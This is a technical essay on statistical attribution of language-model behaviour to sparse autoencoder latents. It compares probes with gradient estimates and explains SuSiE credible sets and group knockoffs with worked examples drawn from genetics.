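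More generally, the observations don't determine α when the average edit points partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions, while the models' activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions per token. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed directions. The argument is weaker for a large and varied sample, and it fails if the activations vary in every direction. It also doesn't apply to a researcher who has the model's weights and can compute the gradient instead of inferring it from observations.

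### Why a probe predicts the wrong effect

A linear probe can mispredict an intervention even with plenty of data. Guo and colleagues regress the output on the latent's score at the last token, which is how far the activation there points along d_j. They multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes to this score, and call the result the probe-implied change, ρ(Δ). Its difference from α splits exactly into three terms:

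ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

They give a small example of each. The last column below, the exact effect of making the whole edit, follows from their formulas.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | (x, x) | Second entry | Add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
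| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual arises when the output is nonlinear. For example, the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has slope 1, but the curve x³, which passes through both points, has slope 3 at each.

The omitted-variable term arises when another variable changes with the latent in the data but stays fixed during the edit. In the example, the two entries are always equal and the model uses only the second, just as the toy model above uses A and ignores B. The other variable can also be the same latent at another token. If a latent never fires at the last token, a probe that reads only that token predicts that ablating the latent has no effect, regardless of its effect at other tokens.

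Edit-gradient covariance arises because ablation makes a bigger edit where the latent is more active, and the model may also be more sensitive there. In the example, the edit is −2 where the slope is 1, and zero where the slope is zero. Multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives −0.5, but averaging the products gives −1. The covariance is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt.

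In the last row, the probe gives the correct effect for the full ablation, and α is off by a factor of two because the slope at 2 doesn't hold down to 0. So α is only a local estimate of the effect, and its accuracy has to be checked by experiment.

### The experiments

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks covered factual recall (such as capitals and birthplaces), antonyms, last letters, patterns set by examples in the prompt, and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them. They chose most candidate latents using FDFI, an importance score designed for correlated variables. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer, standardized within each task.

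One study fitted probes only within groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length. When the groups were pooled, most of a typical probe's slope came from differences in answer and length between groups, and little came from the latent's relation to the output within a group.

In the main test, they ablated one latent at a time and compared the actual change with two predictions, one from the gradient on that prompt and one from the probe:

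| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's sign figures look worse than guessing because the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last token, and a prediction of zero counts as a miss. Probes that average the latent's score over all tokens of the prompt give a fairer comparison because they almost never predicted zero. Their predictions still had the opposite sign to α in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average, and typically overstated α's size by a factor of 3 to 18.

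The gradient predicted the signs of the changes better than their sizes. Its predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only at about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

In all 380 pairs of a latent and a task, chosen for their large probe slopes, α was closer than the probe to the effect of a very small steering step. This is nearly true by definition, since α is the slope that a very small step measures. Larger steps are a more informative test. When the step was as large as the latent's highest activation, α had the right sign for about 95 to 98% of the FDFI candidates. At five times that size, α was off by more than half its own value for 65 to 74% of them. Researchers who use steps that large should measure the effect directly.

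The choice of estimand also changed which latents ranked highest. In each of 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by α had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average advantage included zero. In Gemma-2-2B, FDFI's sets had larger effects on average. The "Turkish" example, in which the 23rd-ranked latent mattered more than the first, is only an illustration, because the rule that picked it required α's set to have the larger effect.

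### What stays uncertain in an open model

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a network has no internal randomness once the prompt and the intervention are fixed. Running the model with and without an edit therefore gives the exact effect on that prompt. Geneticists with two variants that always occur together can't do anything comparable to the people in their sample, whereas one ablation each is enough to separate latents A and B. (If either latent alone could sustain the output, single ablations would miss both, and the researcher would have to ablate them together.)

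Uncertainty comes in when the researcher generalizes. Asiaee writes the target as an average,

θ = E[score(X, I)]

where X comes from a stated distribution of prompts and I from a stated distribution of interventions. The first source of doubt is that the researcher has only a finite sample of prompts. For a score between 0 and 1, a 95% interval has a half-width of at most √(log(40) / 2n) with n prompts. If ablating a latent flips the answer on 60 of 200 prompts, the estimate is 30%, give or take 9.6 percentage points. This holds only if the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. For someone who checks the result as it comes in and stops when it looks good, Asiaee's simplest valid interval is about twice as wide, at 19 points. A more refined method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to certify a result in Asiaee's experiments.

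Even precise estimates of average effects can leave the ranking unclear. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 often vary between prompts by about half their average. With that much variation, 100 prompts would be enough to estimate an average effect to within about 5% (one standard error). Yet when the researchers repeatedly resampled their prompts and searched for the circuit again, two results shared, on average across three models and three tasks, only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Their search used approximate effects, which were noisier, and a cutoff can turn a small change in a score into a different list. The same can happen with nearly tied latents.

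Credible sets and knockoffs both address uncertainty from a finite sample. A credible set expresses it as a probability, and a knockoff test limits the expected share of findings that are false over repeated samples. But when researchers apply them to recorded activations, both methods concern conditional dependence. Candès and colleagues prove that, in a standard regression model where no variable is exactly predictable from the others, a variable has a non-zero coefficient exactly when it is informative about the outcome given the rest.

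For the four latents in the toy model, fine-mapping should return two credible sets, {A, B} and {C}. The first is reasonable because A and B are identical in the data and one of them does affect the output. The second would identify C with high confidence, even though ablating C does nothing. These methods can therefore suggest candidates for a claim about interventions but can't confirm them.

A larger sample doesn't help with the choice of intervention. Ablating D to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting it to its average value changes nothing, because it is always at its average. Setting A to its average of 0.5 moves the output by 1 on every prompt, up on half of them and down on the other half, so the average change is zero. These results are all correct answers to different questions, and a probability attached to a latent doesn't help the researcher choose which question to ask.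 *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports one test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in which changing both the replacement value and the way of averaging scores gave a circuit that overlapped by only 9% with the typical one. The practical remedy is to state the intervention and repeat the analysis with a reasonable alternative.

The choice of dictionary is harder to deal with. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares training runs at several dictionary sizes. With 512 latents, 92% had a match in the other run. With 32,768, only 54% did, although the larger dictionaries also allowed twice as many latents to fire at once. The effect of steering along a given vector is a fact about the model, whichever dictionary the vector came from, but the dictionary determines whether that vector is on the list of candidates.

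Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that almost never reappeared in other runs lay in a subspace that did reappear, which suggests that each run divides the same region differently. But that region has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so its stability does little to identify which small group a particular latent belongs to. Guo and colleagues repeated part of their study with a second dictionary for three of their models and again found that probe slopes far exceeded α. Their conclusion about probes therefore doesn't depend on a single dictionary, although an attribution to a named latent still might.

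Credible sets and knockoffs take the list of variables as given, so neither accounts on its own for doubt about the list itself. A researcher could extend the list by pooling latents from several training runs. Latents that recur across runs would then appear as near-duplicates, which a credible set could report together.

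## Reporting a credible set instead of a single latent

Neighboring genetic variants often have correlations above 0.99, and sometimes exactly 1. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", for this setting. SuSiE produces credible sets directly, and its mathematics isn't specific to DNA.

### Two identical pairs

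The method starts from an ordinary linear regression:

y = Xb + e

Here y holds the outcome for each of n observations, X has one column of data for each of p variables, b holds the variables' coefficients, and e is normally distributed noise. A variable with a non-zero coefficient is an effect variable. To apply this to latents, a researcher would treat each prompt as an observation, use a measure such as the log-probability of the correct answer as y, and put each latent's activations in its own column of X.

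Suppose there are four variables, and only 1 and 4 are effect variables. In the data, however, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, and there are no other correlations. No amount of data can show whether variable 1 or variable 2 has the effect. But enough data can support this statement:

(b₁ ≠ 0 or b₂ ≠ 0) and (b₃ ≠ 0 or b₄ ≠ 0)

Most methods for selecting variables don't produce statements like this. The lasso, for example, chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. Since x₁ and x₂ are identical, the fit depends only on b₁ + b₂. A coefficient of 1 on either variable alone, or of 0.5 on each, gives the same fit and the same penalty. The software returns one of these solutions without reporting that the others are equally good.

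The elastic net adds a second penalty on the squared coefficients. An even split reduces this penalty from 1² = 1 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the elastic net selects all four variables. This implies that b₁ and b₂ are both non-zero, which is false.

Testing the selected variables afterwards doesn't help. If the lasso selects variable 2, its coefficient can be estimated precisely because variable 2 is a perfect copy of variable 1. Wang and colleagues point out that even tests designed to account for selection can then give the wrong variable a highly significant p-value.

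A Bayesian analysis does contain the right information. It starts with a prior that favors few effects and computes a posterior probability for each combination of variables. Here the combinations {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} would each have a probability of about 0.25. But most software reduces this to one number per variable, the posterior inclusion probability (PIP):

PIP_j = Pr(b_j ≠ 0 | X, y)

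All four PIPs are about 0.5. The same PIPs would result from a posterior divided equally between {1, 2} and {3, 4}, where one pair has two effects and the other has none. A reader who sees only the PIPs can't distinguish these cases.

### What a credible set claims

A credible set of level ρ is a set of variables that contains at least one effect variable with probability ρ or greater. The aim is to report as many credible sets as the data support, each with as few members as possible. In the toy case, the right report is two sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

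Geneticists have also used "credible set" for a set meant to contain every effect variable, as Hormozdiari and colleagues did in 2014. In the toy case this would be {1, 2, 3, 4}, which doesn't show that each pair contains an effect. Wang and colleagues consider such a set unattainable without strong assumptions about how few effects there are, because a finite sample can't rule out a tiny effect for any variable.

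A latent that appears in no credible set may still have an effect, so reporting a set of two latents does not show that the rest of the dictionary is irrelevant.

### Finding one effect

SuSiE is built from a simpler model called single-effect regression, in which exactly one of p variables has a non-zero coefficient. The prior probability that it is variable j is π_j, usually 1/p for every variable. The non-zero coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ₀².

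To fit this model, the researcher first regresses y on each variable alone. Each regression gives an estimated coefficient, its standard error s_j, and the ratio of the two, the z-score z_j. The next step is to compute a Bayes factor for each variable, which is how much more probable the data are if that variable has the effect than if none does. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give the formula:

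BF_j = √( s_j² / (σ₀² + s_j²) ) × exp( (z_j² / 2) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + s_j²) )

The probability that variable j is the effect variable is then its share of the total, weighted by the priors:

α_j = π_j BF_j / (π_1 BF_1 + … + π_p BF_p)

With only one effect, α_j is variable j's PIP. To form a credible set, the researcher sorts the variables from largest to smallest α_j and adds them one at a time until their α_j values sum to at least ρ.

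Suppose four latents, P, Q, R and T, have z-scores of 6.0, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.0. Their priors and standard errors are equal, and the prior variance σ₀² is nine times the squared standard error. The fraction in the exponent is then 0.9, so each Bayes factor is proportional to exp(0.45z²). The square root is the same for all four latents, so it cancels.

| Latent | z | 0.45z² | Weight relative to P | PIP | Running total |
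|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.0 | 16.20 | 1 | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| Q | 5.8 | 15.14 | 0.346 | 0.243 | 0.947 |
| R | 5.5 | 13.61 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 1.000 |
| T | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.0000006 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The 90% credible set is {P, Q}. The 95% set also includes R, because P and Q have a combined probability of only 0.947. Reporting only the top-ranked latent, P, would omit the model's probability of about 30% that the effect belongs to another latent.

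The result depends on the prior variance. LocusZoom, a tool for plotting genetic associations, uses the simpler weight exp(z²/2), which the formula approaches as the prior variance grows. With that weight, P and Q have a combined probability of 0.959, so R drops out of the 95% set. If the prior variance equals the squared standard error, the weight is exp(0.25z²), the PIP of P falls to 0.56, and even the 90% set needs three members. A researcher should therefore report the prior along with the set, or estimate the prior variance from the data, which SuSiE can do.

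The result also depends on the number of candidates. Suppose the researcher includes all 16,000 latents in a dictionary, and nearly all of them are unrelated to the outcome. An unrelated latent has an average weight of about 3, while P has a weight of about 11 million, so the rest of the dictionary would receive only about 0.3% of the probability. But if the strongest latent had a z-score of 4, its weight would be about 1,300 and its PIP about 3%. That z-score would look strong for a single latent, but it is weak evidence when the latent is the best of 16,000. Starting with a short list of latents chosen for their high z-scores would hide this weakness.

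More data can shrink a credible set only if the latents in it have different activations. Doubling the number of prompts in the example should multiply the z-scores by about 1.4, which would raise the PIP of P to about 0.90 and shrink the 95% set to P and Q. If P and Q had identical activations, their PIPs would stay equal however many prompts the researcher added.

### Finding several effects

A behavior may depend on more than one latent. SuSiE allows for this by writing the coefficients as a sum of L vectors, each with exactly one non-zero entry:

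b = b_1 + b_2 + … + b_L

The researcher chooses L, which is the largest number of effects the model can include. If all but one of these vectors were known, finding the last would be a single-effect regression on whatever the others left unexplained. The fitting procedure, called iterative Bayesian stepwise selection, uses this fact repeatedly:

1. Set the estimates b̄_1, …, b̄_L to zero.
2. For effect l, subtract the predictions of all the other effects from the outcome. This leaves the residual r̄_l = y − X(sum of the other b̄'s).
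3. Fit a single-effect regression to r̄_l. This gives each variable a probability α_lj and an estimated coefficient μ_lj, which is what the coefficient would be if that variable had the effect.
4. Set each entry of b̄_l to α_lj × μ_lj.
5. Do steps 2 to 4 for every effect from 1 to L, then start again with the first. Stop when the estimates settle.

In the toy case, suppose variable 1 has a coefficient of 2 and variable 4 has a coefficient of 1. The first regression finds the larger effect but can't separate variables 1 and 2, so it gives each a probability of 0.5 and an estimated coefficient of about 2. Step 4 then sets b̄_1 to (1, 1, 0, 0). Because x₁ = x₂, the predicted contribution is x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁, which matches the true contribution. The procedure can therefore remove the whole effect from the outcome without identifying which variable it belongs to.

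The second regression fits what remains and gives variables 3 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each. The two resulting credible sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, are correct. Ordinary stepwise selection would have chosen one variable from each pair arbitrarily.

Revisiting earlier effects is important because the variable most correlated with the outcome can have no effect on it. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each have a coefficient of 1, and a third has no effect but has a correlation of 0.6 with both. If the outcome is regressed on the third variable alone, its coefficient is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is larger than either real effect, so a ranking by correlation would put it first.

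Wang and colleagues ran SuSiE on a simulation with 1,000 genetic variants, two of which had true effects. After one pass, SuSiE produced a credible set that contained the variant with the strongest correlation but neither of the variants with true effects. After ten passes, it had produced two credible sets, with 3 and 37 variants. Each contained a variant with a true effect, and neither contained the variant with the strongest correlation.

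Once the estimates have settled, each of the L effects has its own probabilities and therefore its own credible set. A variable's overall PIP is the probability that at least one of the effects belongs to it:

PIP_j = 1 − (1 − α_1j)(1 − α_2j) … (1 − α_Lj)

For instance, a latent with a probability of 0.5 for the first effect and 0.02 for the second has a PIP of 1 − 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.51.

These probabilities are approximate when L is greater than 1. The exact posterior for several effects is hard to compute, so SuSiE searches for the closest distribution to it in which the L effects are independent. Wang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

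Some earlier approximations treated the individual variables as independent and often selected just one of two identical variables. SuSiE gives identical variables with equal priors the same probabilities after every pass. This would be useful for near-duplicate latents, because their order in the dictionary wouldn't affect the result.

Computing time shouldn't be an obstacle. The time for each pass is proportional to n × p × L. Fitting a simulated data set with 1,000 observations and 50,000 variables took 43 seconds on an ordinary workstation, about half as long as the lasso with its usual tuning procedure. Many public dictionaries have fewer than 50,000 latents.

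### Removing uninformative sets

The researcher rarely knows how many effects there are, but setting L too high usually does little harm. Once the procedure has accounted for all the detectable effects, it spreads the probability of each remaining one over many variables. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, an unused effect would give each latent a probability of about 1/16,000, so its 95% credible set would have about 15,200 members. Such a set may well contain an effect variable, but it is too large to help identify it.

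SuSiE removes these sets with a purity filter, which discards any credible set with a purity below 0.5. Purity is the smallest absolute correlation between any two members of the set. If the correlations are 0.97 between latents P and Q, 0.92 between P and R, and 0.90 between Q and R, the 95% credible set {P, Q, R} has a purity of 0.90, so SuSiE keeps it.

The purity threshold of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, but it rarely mattered in the genetic simulations because most sets had a purity above 0.95 or below 0.05. Sets of latents may not split this clearly, since latents that share a feature can have almost any correlation.

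High purity also doesn't show that a set is correct, because purity measures only how correlated the set's members are. A software tutorial from Stephens Lab, the University of Chicago group behind SuSiE, analyzes data with additional effects too small to locate. Raising the purity threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removed some false credible sets but left others, whose members were highly correlated although none was an effect variable.

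### How the sets performed in simulations

To measure how often the sets are right, Wang and colleagues simulated outcomes with known effects. They used the real genotypes of 574 people, which kept the natural correlations between variants. A typical variant had a correlation above 0.9 with eight others. In the main simulations, each data set had 1,000 variants, of which one to five affected the outcome. The variants explained 5% to 40% of the variation in the outcome. There were 6,000 data sets in all.

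They compared SuSiE with two other methods that report groups of variables. DAP-G is also Bayesian, but forms its groups by heuristic rules. Hierarchical testing arranges the variables in a tree, with similar variables on nearby branches. It then tests whether the whole tree contains an effect, tests smaller and smaller branches, and reports the smallest that are still significant.

In the table, coverage is the share of reported sets that contain a true effect variable, and power is the share of effect variables that appear in some set. The target coverage for SuSiE and DAP-G was 95%. The hierarchical method has no directly equivalent target, so the researchers chose a significance level that gave it similar coverage.

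| True effects | Method | Coverage | Power | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SuSiE | 0.98 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 1 | DAP-G | 0.99 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 1 | Hierarchical | 0.94 | 0.97 | 8 |
| 3 | SuSiE | 0.93 | 0.52 | 6 |
| 3 | DAP-G | 0.91 | 0.49 | 7 |
| 3 | Hierarchical | 0.95 | 0.39 | 34 |
| 5 | SuSiE | 0.90 | 0.37 | 7 |
| 5 | DAP-G | 0.87 | 0.32 | 9 |
| 5 | Hierarchical | 0.98 | 0.24 | 54 |

SuSiE had the highest power throughout, and its sets were no larger than DAP-G's. Its coverage fell below 95% with three or more effects and was 90% with five. With five effects, hierarchical testing had better coverage, but it found fewer effects and its typical group had 54 members.

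Wang and colleagues attribute the large groups partly to the tree. Suppose the tree joins variables 2 and 3 at the lowest level, but the data narrow the effect to variable 1 or 2. No branch contains just those two, so the method has to report {1, 2, 3}. Clustering latents by the similarity of their decoder directions and then testing each cluster would have the same drawback. SuSiE forms its sets from the evidence about the outcome, so the researcher doesn't have to define groups beforehand.

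SuSiE has low power when there are several effects. With five, it missed almost two-thirds of them, so a latent's absence from the sets is only weak evidence that it has no effect. Some of this loss of power may be avoidable. *Bayesian Linear Programming* (BLiP) selects groups using SuSiE's output, and *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022) explains why the combination can have much higher power than SuSiE alone.

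Coverage also depends on the data matching the method's assumptions. The simulated data here did, because the outcomes came from a linear model with few effects and normal noise. In data with no effects, every reported set would be wrong and the coverage would be zero. *SuSiE 2.0* (McCreight, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adds a variant for harder cases, SuSiE-ash, which gives better-calibrated results when strong effects occur alongside moderate ones.

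Wang and colleagues also applied SuSiE to real data from 87 people, looking for genetic variants that affect splicing, the process by which cells cut and join RNA copied from genes. They found 2,652 credible sets with a median size of 7 variants. Only 457 sets (17%) contained a single variant, so naming just one variant for each of the others would have hidden the ambiguity found with SuSiE.

### When the fit gets stuck

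The fitting procedure can also miss obvious effects. Wang and colleagues give an example from change-point detection, which means finding when the average of a series jumps. They express this as a regression in which the column for time t is 0 up to t and 1 afterwards, so its coefficient is the size of the jump at t.

In a series with seven jumps, every jump was in one of SuSiE's credible sets, and every set contained a jump. But SuSiE found no jumps and reported no credible sets for a second series, constructed so that its average changes and soon afterwards returns to its original level.

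The procedure misses the two jumps because it updates one effect at a time, and each update has to improve the fit. Adding only the first jump makes the fit worse, because it shifts the predicted average for the whole rest of the series. Adding both jumps at once would improve the fit, but the procedure never does this. When the researchers started it from the correct solution, it kept both jumps and its objective was much higher (−148.2 compared with −181.8), so the model could represent the answer but the search had failed to find it.

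Similarly, the procedure might find neither of two correlated latents that have opposite effects. If their correlation is 0.95 and their coefficients are 1 and −1, regressing on each alone gives coefficients of only 0.05 and −0.05. A researcher who suspects this can start the procedure from several solutions, such as one from the lasso, and keep the resulting fit with the highest objective. Zou and colleagues added a refinement step that sometimes finds a better fit, and Stephens Lab's *News and Updates* lists improvements to that step in version 2.0 of the software.

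Wang and colleagues also had trouble getting the procedure to converge when there were many effects, such as 200 among 1,000 variables. A behavior that depends a little on hundreds of latents might cause the same problem.

### Outcomes that are not Gaussian

The original method assumes the outcome is a number with normally distributed noise. A log-probability may roughly fit this assumption, but many behaviors are recorded as yes or no, such as whether the model refused a request. The usual choice for these is logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes.

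When the outcome is a yes or a no, two parts of the procedure have to change. In step 2, subtracting the other effects' predictions from the outcome no longer makes sense, so the researcher adds them to the regression as a fixed term, called an offset, while estimating the next effect. The Bayes factor also no longer has an exact formula, so the researcher has to approximate it.

*Another Generalized SuSiE presentation* (Tayeb) describes the resulting procedure in four steps: fit the chosen model to each variable alone, turn the results into Bayes factors and average coefficients, use the predictions as offsets for the next effect, and repeat. *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Cox Proportional Hazards Model* (Yang, Tayeb and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for the time until an event, such as a diagnosis of asthma, and notes that the same approach would work with logistic regression.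 Unlike the original procedure, this version has no proof of convergence, but it generally converged in the paper's experiments.

For non-Gaussian models, Yang and colleagues modify the ordinary formula for the Bayes factor by replacing z²/2 with the actual rise in the log-likelihood between a coefficient of zero and the best estimate. The two are equal for a linear model with known noise, but z²/2 is only an approximation for other models. According to Tayeb, putting z-scores from a non-Gaussian model into the ordinary formula can give a Bayes factor that is wrong by an order of magnitude when the z-score is large. The modified formula takes little extra work and was much more accurate in Yang and colleagues' simulations.

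They tested both approaches on simulated outcomes with up to three effects among 1,000 real variants. The generalized procedure's credible sets had about 95% coverage. When they instead gave the z-scores to the version of SuSiE that works from summary data, coverage fell as low as 60%. The generalized procedure's PIPs were less reliable than its credible sets. In simulations with 50,000 people, only 84% of the variants with a PIP of at least 0.95 actually had an effect, though for most competing methods the figure was 35% or less.

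Large z-scores are likely in studies of latents, since a researcher can generate thousands of prompts and some latents correlate strongly with a behavior. In the extreme case, if a latent fires on every prompt that the model refuses and on no others, logistic regression has no finite best estimate for its coefficient, so the first step fails for the most convincing candidate. Using the original method with a continuous outcome, such as the log-probability of a refusal, is probably better where possible.

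### Applying the method to a dictionary

SuSiE has been used outside genetics. *Computationally efficient segmentation for non-stationary time series with oscillatory patterns* (2026) adapts single-effect regression so that selecting one variable adds two coefficients, one for each of two data matrices. This might suit latents that are active at more than one token. One matrix could hold activations at the last token and the other activations earlier in the prompt, so a single credible set would cover a latent's effects at both.

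As of December 2026, no published study appears to have reported a credible set of SAE latents, though doing so would be simple. With the numbers from the example above, a researcher could write that the log-probability of the answer depends on at least one of latents P and Q (90% credible set, PIPs of 0.70 and 0.24, purity of 0.97). This claim would be about conditional dependence, not the effect of an ablation.

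Other researchers could also check the result without rerunning the model. Zou and colleagues show that, for standardized data, SuSiE gives the same answer from the z-scores, the correlations between variables and the sample size as it does from the full data. But the correlations must come from the same sample as the z-scores. Geneticists often have to use correlations from a different group of people, and the mismatch can make the results inaccurate. The mismatch could be severe for latents, because their correlations depend heavily on the choice of prompts. A researcher should therefore publish the correlations from the prompts used in the analysis.

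The closest existing work, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), instead uses knockoffs to select individual latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. This approach has trouble with near-duplicates. In the toy case with two identical pairs, a method that controls false findings among individual variables would select nothing, because the evidence for each variable is no stronger than the evidence for its copy. It could report an effect only by testing each pair as a group.

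## Testing groups of latents with knockoffs

A researcher who tests thousands of latents at once will find some that seem related to the behavior by chance. The false discovery rate (FDR) measures how much of a method's output consists of such mistakes:

FDR = E[false findings / max(1, all findings)]

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the fraction of a study's findings that are false, averaged over repeated studies. Candès and colleagues count a finding as false if the variable is null, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome once the other variables are known.

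Most methods that limit the FDR start from a p-value for each variable. A p-value for the correlation between a latent and the outcome is easy to compute, but testing for correlation also selects latents that merely accompany an important one. Valid p-values for conditional dependence are much harder to get when there are many variables or the form of the relationship is unknown. Knockoffs don't need p-values, and they require the researcher to know how the latents vary together but not how the outcome depends on them.

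### Comparing each latent with an artificial copy

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that keeps its correlations with the other variables. The researcher generates the copies without looking at the outcome, so a copy can be related to the outcome only through its resemblance to the real variables. If a latent predicts the outcome no better than its copy, the test provides no evidence that the latent carries information about the outcome beyond what the other latents provide.

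The copies have to satisfy the swap condition: exchanging any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. With three latents, for example, exchanging the second and third means that

(X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃) has the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃)

where X̃₂ is the knockoff of X₂. It follows that X̃₂ must have the same correlation with X₁ as X₂ does.

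The researcher then fits one model to all the latents and all the knockoffs together. With the lasso, a common score for latent j is

W_j = |coefficient of latent j| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

Other measures of importance also work, as long as exchanging a latent with its knockoff reverses the sign of W_j and leaves the other scores unchanged. A large positive score is evidence that the latent matters. Candès and colleagues prove that a null latent's score is equally likely to be positive or negative, independent of the signs of the other null latents' scores. We can therefore use the number of large negative scores to estimate how many of the large positive scores belong to null latents.

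The knockoff+ procedure uses this to set a threshold. For each candidate value t, it estimates the false share as

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t)

It takes the smallest t for which this estimate is at most the target q and reports every latent with a score of at least t. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) gives a proof that the FDR is then at most q. The result holds for any number of observations and any relationship between the variables and the outcome, if the swap condition holds exactly.

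The 1 in the numerator can change the result. One of Hemerik's exercises has six scores (0.7, 1.1, −0.8, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.6) and a target of 0.2. At t = 0.5, five scores are at least 0.5 and one is at most −0.5. Without the 1, the estimate is 1/5, which meets the target, so the procedure reports five variables. With the 1, the estimate is 2/5, and no other threshold gives a lower one, so knockoff+ reports nothing. The version without the 1 controls only a weaker quantity, in which the denominator is the number of findings plus 1/q. If all five findings in the exercise were false, this quantity would be 5/10.

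### Why correlation weakens the test

For variables with a joint normal distribution and a variance of 1, a standard construction gives each variable a correlation of 1 − s_j with its own knockoff. A larger s_j makes the two easier to tell apart. But the values have to satisfy

2Σ − diag(s) ⪰ 0

where Σ is the correlation matrix and ⪰ 0 means that no eigenvalue is negative. The equal-correlation construction uses the same s for every variable, which makes the largest allowed value the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

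If two latents have a correlation of 0.95, the eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05, so s = 0.1. Each knockoff then has a correlation of 0.90 with its original. The swap condition requires the first latent's knockoff to correlate with the second latent as strongly as the first latent does, so the knockoff must also resemble the first latent. Setting s to 0 for one latent would allow an s of 0.195 for the other, but the knockoff of the latent with s = 0 would be an exact copy of it.

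*Decorrelation Before Variable Selection* (2026) explains that the original knockoff filter for linear regression tests each variable through the difference between the variable and its knockoff. The variance of this difference is 2s, so the number of observations needed to detect an effect of a given size grows roughly in proportion to 1/s. For two latents that are independent of all others, this gives:

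| Correlation between the latents | s | Correlation with own knockoff | Prompts needed, relative to s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | No number is enough |

Much of this difficulty comes from trying to separate the two latents at all. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.95 also makes the variance of each coefficient about ten times larger than it would be if the latents were uncorrelated.

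The largest allowed s isn't always the best choice. In the example, setting s = 0.1 makes the standardized columns satisfy X₁ + X̃₁ = X₂ + X̃₂ on every prompt. If the two latents have equal and opposite effects, the outcome depends on X₁ − X₂, which equals X̃₂ − X̃₁. The knockoffs then explain the outcome exactly as well as the real latents and incur the same lasso penalty, so the test has no power. *Decorrelation Before Variable Selection* cites work by Spector and Janson that demonstrates this kind of power loss and proposes other ways to choose s.

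### Knockoffs for a group

The alternative is to test the two latents together. Chu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to genome-wide association studies*, state the null hypothesis for a group G as

X_G ⊥ Y | X_−G

This means the latents in the group together add no information about the outcome Y once all the latents outside the group are known. Group knockoffs only have to satisfy the swap condition for whole groups. The researcher never swaps one member without the others, so the knockoff of the first latent no longer has to correlate with the second latent.

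The covariance between the variables and their knockoffs is Σ − S, where S has one block per group in place of the single values s_j. Any entry within a block may be non-zero, but entries between groups must be zero. As before, neither S nor 2Σ − S may have a negative eigenvalue.

If the two latents from the example are independent of the rest, the researcher can set their block of S equal to their block of Σ. The difference is then zero, so their knockoffs are uncorrelated with the original pair but still have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. The group's score is the sum of its members' absolute coefficients minus the same sum for their knockoffs. The researcher sets the threshold as before, but counts groups instead of individual latents.

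*The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (Dai and Barber, 2016) introduced group knockoffs and compared them with single-variable knockoffs in a simulation. It used 3,000 observations of 1,000 variables in 200 groups of five, with 20 groups affecting the outcome. As the correlation within groups rose from 0 to 0.9, single-variable knockoffs lost power rapidly, while group knockoffs lost little. Both methods kept the FDR below the target. The simulation favored group testing because every variable in an important group affected the outcome, whereas perhaps only one or two latents in a group would affect a model's behavior.

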